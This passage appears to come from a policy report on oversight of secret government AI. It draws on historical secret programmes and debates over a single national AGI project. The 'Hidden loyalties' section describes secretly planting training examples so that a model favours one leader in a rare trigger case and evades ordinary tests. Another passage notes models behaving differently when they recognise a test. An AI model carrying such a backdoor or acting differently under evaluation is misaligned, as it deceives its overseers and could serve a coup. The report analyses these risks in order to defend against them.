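Some reporting duties are already law. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

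The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, about two years after the act passed. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it has gone beyond research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues fear that this definition excludes some of the most powerful systems, which may be open to only a few users. A committee of senior officials must also report to Congress on advanced AI by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed that it had done so.

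### A board of cleared experts

Legislators have many other duties, so Deeks also suggests a standing expert board with access to secrets. She offers as a possible model the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patel strongly supports the idea but thinks the existing board, which has examined facial recognition at airports, would need a broader mission and much more money to cover national security AI as a whole.

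Such a board could employ engineers to test models on difficult cases, much as cleared research centres could test frontier models before release. It could also look for patterns across agencies. If the same model made 50 similar identification mistakes, the board would see a fault in the system, even if each mistake on its own looked like an analyst's carelessness.

The board's weakness is political. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs for most of its formal work. A new AI board would have the same problem unless Congress could protect its members from dismissal, and courts are increasingly willing to let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies.

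Patel would therefore also strengthen the overseers inside agencies. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing for privacy and civil liberties offices, link their budgets to AI spending and let them report directly to congressional committees. She also considers separating the promotion of AI from its supervision, but warns that supervisors could lose influence if they had no part in daily work.

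Deeks hopes that technology companies and foreign allies can restrain agencies too, since both sometimes know about secret systems and have something the government needs. Patel doubted in 2025 that companies would restrain them, because they were promoting AI as a national security necessity. Anthropic's refusal the next year showed that one company would, but the Pentagon cut it off in response.

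### Making agencies review what they keep secret

Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about the government's intentions. The military, for example, would explain why it uses AI in its decisions and how it checks that predictive algorithms comply with international law. Patel warns that agencies could satisfy this with boilerplate. In a directive, the Pentagon already promises "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate" or specifying who decides.

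In a 2024 Just Security article, Patel calls for a law requiring agencies to review important documents and publish whatever does not need to stay secret. These could include lists of AI systems, assessments of their effects, studies of how well they work and legal memoranda. If removing secrets would make a document unintelligible, the agency would publish a summary instead. Patel adds that preparing the documents would strengthen internal overseers, because agencies would almost certainly have to involve them.

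The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that secret rulings can be published in part. Since 2015 the government has had to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. In October 2018 the court found that FBI rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans violated both federal statute and the Constitution. The government published a redacted version of the opinion a year later. Readers could learn what agents had done wrong and why the judge objected, but not whom the FBI was investigating.

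An earlier case shows why Patel wants the review to be compulsory. In 2011 the court found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and ruled part of the programme unlawful. The public learned of the ruling only in 2013, when officials released the opinion after Edward Snowden's leaks and a lawsuit by a civil liberties group.

An agency could make a similar disclosure about AI, stating how often a model makes errors when matching names, the rule for checking its answers and how many people were wrongly placed on a watchlist. None of this would identify an informant or a target. An error rate could help an enemy who knew which mistakes the model made, so the agency might reasonably publish a range and withhold the details.

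Court opinions suit such a review unusually well, because a judge has already set out the facts, the law and the violations in one document. No court routinely writes anything similar about an AI system. Unless agencies have to list their systems or record their failures, officials would have very little to publish under a declassification law.

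## What happened in earlier state programmes that were run in secret?

Secret programmes have done the most harm where nobody independent could see the work and stop it. American officials hid experiments on hospital patients partly to avoid lawsuits. A Soviet ministry kept the causes of a reactor accident from engineers who were about to run the same kind of reactor. The US Navy also works in secret, but it lets separate groups of its own engineers keep a submarine in port, and no submarine they certified has been lost at sea. Secrecy has also sometimes kept useful knowledge from an enemy, though it is unclear how much this mattered.

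| Programme | What went wrong | Who did not know | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Delays, a safety risk at a uranium plant, and a race against a rival that had dropped out | Most of Congress and most of the project's own staff | Congressional committees; scientists free to compare notes |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, from 1947 | Hidden experiments on patients and a deliberate release of radiation | Patients, neighbours and the public | A separate regulator; the courts |
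| Leningrad reactor, 1975 | Design flaws that later contributed to the Chernobyl disaster | Operators of the same reactors elsewhere | An independent nuclear regulator |
| Sverdlovsk laboratory, 1979 | An anthrax leak that killed at least 66 people | Residents, their doctors and foreign governments | Safety inspectors from outside the laboratory |
| USS *Thresher*, 1963 | A submarine sank with 129 people aboard | The public, for most of the details | Engineers with the power to delay its dive |

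### Compartments and hidden money in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He split the work into compartments, so most of the staff knew only what their own jobs required.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought such rules had wasted time even before Groves took over. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), he complained that since autumn 1940 officials had stopped related research groups from freely exchanging views. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi were studying nuclear fission while Harold Urey's group studied how to separate the explosive form of uranium. Because the groups had too little contact, Szilard wrote, he and Fermi did not realise that separated uranium could make a small bomb, although they had done the relevant measurements. The British government pointed this out to the Americans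 in mid-1941, after a handful of British physicists had discussed both subjects together. Although Szilard was an aggrieved critic and the project went on to build working bombs in about three years, his example is specific and concerns the most important fact in the programme, that a small bomb was possible.

The compartments also made one plant more dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating uranium without knowing how the bomb worked, and did not realise that enriched uranium is much more dangerous when wet, because water slows neutrons and makes a chain reaction easier to start. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army at first refused to let a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory visit the plant, because it wanted to keep all of the laboratory's information in one place. He later told the Army that his laboratory would not take responsibility for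 the plant's safety unless the staff there learned how the process worked, according to a passage quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2013). The Army gave in. Feynman told the story decades later and enjoyed telling stories against the Army, but it is a clear example of someone inside a secret programme withholding approval to force a change.

Congress had less success. Officials first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944 Congress voted $800 million for it under the heading "expediting production", but only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The War Department also refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee visit the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State.

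By February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, and Congressman Albert Engel was threatening an investigation. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945), the under secretary, describes meeting Engel and two colleagues to calm them down. He told them he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that the country's best scientists and companies were behind it. He then advised showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs and sending four discreet members of Congress to see the main sites. Engel might have learned from this whether the Army had overpaid for roads and housing, but not whether the project was wise.

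The Army was less successful at keeping spies out. Investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Several Soviet agents and sympathisers still got into the project, so Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than Truman did as a senator.

### Racing a rival that had dropped out

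American scientists wanted the bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) reports that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme and had assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort, and they kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

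British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that German work on an atomic bomb was making no progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories, decided that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Americans continued their own programme, and in August 1945 they dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

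Critics of arms races argue from this history that people in a secret programme cannot easily check what a rival is doing, so they assume the worst and speed up. They add that secrecy then keeps any reassuring news about the rival from colleagues who might have argued for slowing down. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American officials feared a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that it had only a small number.

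The warning applies better to continuing the Manhattan Project than to starting it. Until 1942 the United States and Germany were in similar positions, and Compton's fear was reasonable. Groves also had a point in 1944, because failing to find a bomb programme does not prove there isn't one, and a mistake could have led to the destruction of a city. It is also unclear whether better information would have changed much. By the end of 1944 even the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany was no longer the target, but only Joseph Rotblat left.

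Even so, nobody outside the programme had the job of asking whether its original purpose still applied. Groves judged the intelligence on Germany himself, even though his project depended on it. A reviewer with access to the British reports could at least have made the president decide openly, among his advisers, whether to continue for a different reason.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's hidden patients

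In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the bomb programme. It produced nuclear weapons and policed the safety of its own plants. From 1954 it also promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power, until Congress split these roles between two new agencies in 1974.

Doctors had injected at least 17 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body stores and excretes it, a secret the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited from the Manhattan Project. In December 1946, one of the project's medical officers recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing that the secrecy rules still protected. An AEC official blocked the release two months later, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the 1995 report of President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments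 (ACHRE), describes the episode.

A 1947 AEC memo made this a general policy, ordering officials to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994).

That same year, the AEC's general manager set rules to protect patients, requiring doctors to obtain informed consent and to have some hope of helping the patient. The plutonium injections had met neither condition. Officials then made public only those secret experiments that met both conditions, so the rules became a reason to keep the others secret. The public could not read the main plutonium report until 1971.

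People inside the AEC noticed that the secrecy had little to do with security. In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory asked again about releasing the reports, and said that two of the laboratory's directors thought this would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused. She had no power to make the decision herself and no outside body to appeal to.

The AEC told the public that it kept secrets only for national security, and it sometimes denied sponsoring any human experiments. ACHRE did find that some of the secrecy was justified and that after about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Presidents have restricted classification to national security since 1951, yet officials reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections. Today's ban on classifying information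 to avoid embarrassment could fail in the same way unless someone outside the agency can read the files.

### Radiation released at Hanford

The Hanford works released radioactive iodine into the air from late 1944. In December 1949 its operators did so deliberately in an experiment called the Green Run, processing nuclear fuel that had cooled for far less time than usual, which let much more radiation escape. According to ACHRE's *What We Now Know*, the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the release at almost 28,000 curies, a unit of radioactivity. About 8,000 curies of it was iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. By comparison, the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 released roughly 20 curies of iodine.

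Families downwind did not find out about the Green Run for 36 years. Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter for the *Spokesman-Review*, began writing about cancers among local farming families in 1984, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. In 1986 the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of old records at activists' request, and ACHRE says that reporters and residents found references to the Green Run in them.

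The Air Force had a real reason to hide the purpose of the test from the Soviet Union, but the people downwind needed to know what was in their milk. A regulator with security clearances could have protected the military secret and still refused to allow the release, or had the milk tested afterwards. But in 1949 the agency that ran Hanford was also the only one responsible for safety there.

### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

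On 30 November 1975 operators at a nuclear power station near Leningrad switched off the wrong turbine, which shut down the reactor. They tried to restart it quickly, partly to meet the electricity production plan. By then xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the reactor, and they had to pull out almost all of the control rods. One part of the core overheated and a fuel channel burst, which released radiation over the surrounding region.

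The reactor in the 1975 Leningrad accident was the first RBMK, a type the Soviet government was also building at Chernobyl. The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive ministry that made nuclear weapons, whereas the energy ministry would run Chernobyl. The weapons ministry investigated the accident itself and did not let the energy ministry's staff take part or even read the results, according to Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*. A trainee from Chernobyl who came to the control room the next day could not read the shift log, because the director had forbidden it. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a reactor channel. Yusov and colleagues rely mostly on memoirs, because the investigators' findings are still unpublished.

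A later review by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, confirms that when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, its operators did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. They also did not understand how dangerous the reactor became with too few rods in the core. Designers had made some changes after 1975, including raising the minimum number of rods. Yusov and colleagues describe these changes as serious, but the IAEA considers them very limited.

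Secrecy was only part of the problem, since a flaw could be disclosed and still go unfixed. In 1983 engineers at a plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. This time the chief designer told the other plants and promised new limits on withdrawing the rods, but he never imposed them, and people forgot about the matter. The same flaw probably helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor, and the IAEA called the failure to fix it "reprehensible".

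Information alone would not have made the plants safe. The Soviet Union had approved the RBMK reactor design even though it broke many of the country's own design rules, and there was no independent regulator that could refuse approval. The IAEA believes that an independent technical review would surely have found the flaws. The reviewers would have needed access to the design and the authority to shut reactors down, but they would not have had to publish anything.

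### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have exposed a breach. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

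Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers removed a clogged air filter without recording it in the log, and the next shift started the equipment without a filter. He heard this from colleagues, so the details are uncertain. If he is right, an inspector who insisted on a second check before every restart could have prevented the leak without revealing the programme to anyone else. A prompt warning would also have helped local doctors, who at first did not know they were treating anthrax.

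The secrecy also hid the programme from people who could have ended it through diplomacy. Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons work. President Nixon had stopped that work in 1969, so they too were competing with a rival that had already stopped.

### When secrecy kept knowledge from an enemy

The best argument for secrecy comes from Fermi and Szilard's decision not to publish a measurement they made in 1940. They had found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard pressed Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly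 from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked.

If Fermi had published, German scientists would have had good reason to doubt Bothe's figure. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, warned that impurities could explain the figure, and officials seem to have thought that purer graphite would cost too much. The silence probably slowed Germany's reactor research. Whether it prevented a German bomb is much harder to show, because Germany gave up its large-scale effort partly for other reasons.

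There is also little evidence on how well the later, much larger system of secrecy worked against Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found hardly any published research on the question and noted that Germany's failure to build a bomb proves little about what it knew. A halt in publication can even reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme.

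Secrecy also made the Manhattan Project faster. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. He could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven methods without defending each one in public. Such secrecy is an advantage in a war, but it also kept Engel from finding out what the money was for.

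Fermi and Szilard withheld one result, which they fully understood, from one enemy for a limited time. Unlike them, the Atomic Energy Commission hid a danger from the people who would suffer from it, and its secrecy did little to protect the country.

### Secret submarines and independent inspectors

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-dive test after nine months of repairs. Within two months the Navy launched SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that submarines stay watertight and can surface if they flood. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) explained the programme to a congressional committee investigating how NASA could improve its safety.

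SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for the budget and the schedule. A separate group of engineers sets the technical requirements, and a third group audits the work. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement without the engineers' agreement. The shipyard must also keep physical evidence that others can check, such as test results for each critical weld. If the evidence is missing, the submarine is not certified for unrestricted diving.

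The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Retired Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who once chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years. Better technology may account for some of the improvement.

The public had little part in this. The Navy began to release most of the inquiry's papers only in 2020, after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2023). But people outside the Navy did see the findings early. Congress scheduled hearings for June 1963 to present the results to its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members could receive nuclear secrets, according to the Naval Submarine League.

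NASA worked much more openly than the secret programmes, but it still lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, both after managers set aside engineers' concerns. Investigators later judged NASA against SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Publicity led to quick and thorough inquiries after each disaster, but it did not give engineers the power to stop a flight.

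Together, the SUBSAFE, Soviet and AEC cases suggest that secrecy from the public does less harm when someone independent has full access and can stop the work. But SUBSAFE is unusually favourable because the Navy badly wants its submarines and crews to come back, whereas the AEC had no such interest in publicising harm to patients or farmers. Internal inspectors are therefore likely to work better against accidents that hurt the programme itself than against harm to outsiders, who may still need courts, elected legislators or the press.

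Internal checks also depend on accurate records. According to US prosecutors, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls over about 30 years, so the paperwork available to the Navy's auditors was false.

### Secret programmes are hard to count

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the secrets that someone eventually revealed, and scandals attract more lawsuits, journalists and official inquiries than routine work does. Many secret programmes may have run safely for decades without anyone writing about them. When an inspector prevented an accident, the only record may be a classified form.

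The opposite error is also possible, because some failures remain hidden. In 1993 Congress's auditors reported 13 deliberate releases of radiation. The known number rose far higher after the energy and defence departments searched their own files. The worst failures may be among the least visible, since officials have the most reason to hide them and sometimes keep poor records. These cases therefore cannot establish whether secret programmes fail more often than open ones. They are better evidence of how particular failures happened and who could have prevented them.

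### Where AI differs from reactors and bombs

Reactor accidents and disease outbreaks leave physical traces that outsiders can find. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, and Meselson's team could map the deaths at Sverdlovsk 13 years later. When a secret AI system gives bad advice, the only traces may be in the agency's own logs. Outsiders are less likely to discover the failure by chance, so it is even more important to have inspectors who can read those logs.

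AI models would also be harder to inspect than submarines. The Navy knows how much pressure a hull must withstand, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model must be. A submarine keeps much the same design for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a weld.

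Some current plans for AI also don't give the people checking the work the power to stop it. For example, the Federation of American Scientists proposes cleared testing centres but would leave that decision to the NSA director. A SUBSAFE auditor has a stronger position, because a submarine can't leave port without a certificate.

AI is easier to oversee than the atomic bomb was in one respect. During the Second World War, most American experts on the bomb worked for the Manhattan Project, which left few people to review it. Today many AI experts work in universities and companies, and a government could give some of them clearances to review its programme. It would have to choose carefully, since many depend on AI companies for their income or research funding.

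AI secrets are easier to steal and use than nuclear secrets were. A country that stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed enormous factories to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. This is a strong reason to guard the weights and the methods for attacking networks, but a much weaker reason to hide accidents from others who run similar systems. The Soviet weapons ministry could have told Chernobyl's operators what had gone wrong at Leningrad without revealing anything about its bombs.

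## Would a single government-run project be easier to oversee?

A single project would give inspectors and legislators one organisation to examine and one official to question. It would also remove the rival companies, whose engineers are among the few outsiders able to spot a hidden fault or a false claim. Oversight would therefore improve only if Congress created a body that could stop the work. The proposals say little about how to keep a president from replacing that body's members.

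### Where the idea comes from

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which Congress set up in 2000, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. Agencies would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give orders for AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill them first. All 12 commissioners approved the report. In the recommendation, the commission did not ask companies to merge or say who would oversee the programme.

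On the day of publication, a journalist objected in The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence". The public cannot fully judge the commission's later recommendations, because its next annual report put one of them, on competition with China in AI and other technologies, in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

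In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028, once frightening demonstrations of AI had changed the mood in Washington. He expected the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture as close to the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin is, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He wants Congress to know about the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

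For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year working out how such a project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. Most of the energy and security specialists thought the government would manage the project's daily work badly. Harris and Harris therefore want companies to do the building and a government department, probably Energy, to supervise them. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, safety research and oversight.

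### How the present arrangement differs

In 2026 the US government has pressed several companies hard without merging them into a single project. It has demanded "any lawful use" of their models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. But the companies still own their models, raise their own money and compete for customers. They can also refuse a contract, sue the government or publish a safety report without its permission.

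Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher calls rough, disputes this. It argues that rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but that a second project can still pay for itself if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. It also argues that officials can get what they want through contracts and partnerships. Events up to December 2026 fit the note's view better, although Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

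### Would the racing stop?

Companies competing to release the best model have a reason to cut safety work short. Aschenbrenner fears that some laboratories would ignore safety, and that the others would struggle to agree to give up part of their lead over China for it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the example of Anthropic's safety policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A merged project could set one rule for when to stop.

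Forethought agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and the government could regulate competing companies instead of merging them. Competition also encourages some safety work, because companies examine their rivals' systems for faults and publish safety research partly to look more responsible.

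The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead, which would leave more time to pause and test. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. Leaders who had justified it to the public as a race would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

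Harris and Harris concede much of this. Everyone they asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide, so Harris and Harris expect China to notice it, speed up and try to disrupt it. They reply that China may already be moving about as fast as it can, citing a planned Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. This is weak evidence of a limit, because China's leading developers are still separate companies and its government could also merge them. Harris and Harris also want the project to work from its first day with American operations to disrupt Chinese AI, which would make a calmer race unlikely.

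### Would the secrets be safer?

Private companies have poor defences against foreign governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses a scale of five security levels from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and only the top two are meant to stop states. No AI company had reached the third level by September 2024. Harris and Harris say that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but many of their sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check this.

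A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Forethought accepts this but expects a single project to attract heavier and earlier attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead require strong security from each company and help them achieve it. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and would have the strongest motive to steal them.

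Better security would also make the project harder to check. Belfield reports that staff at many secure government sites must be citizens, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and get approval before travelling to conferences. They may also work in cramped, windowless rooms. Many AI researchers would not accept these conditions, and others could not qualify because they are not citizens. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Independent experts might have to pass the same vetting before they could read a test result.

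### Would anyone be clearly responsible?

Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

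He also has a point about the present arrangement. When the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, the agency and the companies could each say that the other had made the decision. In a formal project, an official would have to sign the order, so a congressional committee would know whom to summon.

Knowing who is responsible does not give anyone the power to stop that person. Forethought expects a merger to concentrate power because, with no competitor pushing it to sell its best models, the project would leave everyone else with weaker AI than the people in charge have. The project would also work more closely with the White House, since a president has time for only so many projects. Fewer people outside it would have both the technical skill to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Congress could write limits into the project's charter, but officials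 could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

A merger might also rule out a public dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Inside a merged project, Anthropic's objections might have led to an internal memo instead of a lawsuit. But competition did not protect the limits Anthropic had set, because OpenAI was ready to make its own deal.

Harris and Harris also warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons, and letting overseers talk directly to engineers, because some laboratories filter what officials hear. But they say that security requires the group in control to stay small. They leave open how many people should approve a decision and who would check them.

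### How sure is Forethought?

Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects is "probably net bad" because this would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain. It says it could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to slow the companies down, or if China lacked the chips to respond. It could also be wrong if someone designed reliable limits on a single project, though Forethought had seen no convincing plan for doing so.

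The judgement also depends on whether concentrated power or loss of control over AI seems the worse danger. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and says that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks it much more likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that can pause.

Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than how well the government designs or regulates them. It describes two compromises. A central project could train and test the largest models, then share slightly weaker ones with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing models, but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The second compromise would keep rival experts in business while letting the central body block a training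 run.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. If the head of a merged project wanted military AI to take their side in a disputed election, a few trusted engineers could add training examples in which the model favours the head in a rare situation and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary tests would probably miss the rare situation. If the armed forces, the police and the tax office all used copies of the model, every copy would have the same hidden loyalty.

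This is one reason Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup more likely. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, investigators would need to search the training data, study its weights and design unusual tests. They would also need to be independent of whoever planted it. Many people with these skills now work for competing laboratories. After a merger they might work for the project, where the same person could control their jobs and access. Hastings-Woodhouse names a few groups that might stay independent, including METR and Redwood Research, but they are small.

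An officer who gets strange advice from one company's model can also check it against a competitor's. A hidden loyalty in one model does less damage if different agencies use models from different companies.

Having several companies would not remove the risk. A chief executive could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model, and rivals can usually only query a closed model, not inspect its weights or training data. Aschenbrenner worries that the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to overthrow the government.

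A record of who changed a model would help under either arrangement. Harris and Harris suggest "digital chains of custody" and a rule against anyone using a highly persuasive model alone. If the record covered training, independent experts could see who had added which examples before the armed forces adopted the model. But they would need access to the original files, since anyone who had planted a hidden loyalty in the model could also give them a false copy.

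### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a single government project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. The last column of the table covers the case where a president has heard a warning and wants to continue anyway.

| Feature | What it would do | Would it bind the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical staff report dangerous abilities, and protect those who dissent | No, it only delivers the warning |
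| Pause protocols | Let any technical worker halt training, with senior approval for longer pauses | Briefly, and for longer only if the board agrees |
| Board oversight | Require technical experts to approve new training runs and risky uses inside the project | Yes, if Congress gives the board this power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | No |
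| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a coup from inside the project | No |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI treaty | No |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up the project's own research | Only through the board |

The board is therefore the most important feature. Technical teams would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, before and after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it more access. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The president, acting alone, could order a halt but could not order staff to resume work after a safety pause.

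Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must give the safety board access and answer its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. The AI board would need stronger powers, closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors.

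Even a board with a binding vote may not constrain a president who can dismiss its members, as Trump did at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. An AI board left with too few members to vote could still block progress if the law treated the lack of a vote as a refusal. But a president who replaced the members with loyal ones, and had a Senate willing to confirm them, could get any approval he wanted.

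The conflict would probably come early. Hastings-Woodhouse says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects a project that followed her rules to pause. A president who had promised to beat China would then have to accept the delay or bypass the board.

The other features could still make warnings harder to ignore. A technician could stop a training run through one duty officer, then justify the decision to auditors within the hour. A special inspector general could investigate and report to Congress. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

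Her plan would also protect much less well against abuse by the government than against accidents, because the board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its strategic use. A president could use a perfectly reliable model to spy on opponents without the board's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of concentrated power but treats it as outside the scope of her paper.

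### Could allies keep the project honest?

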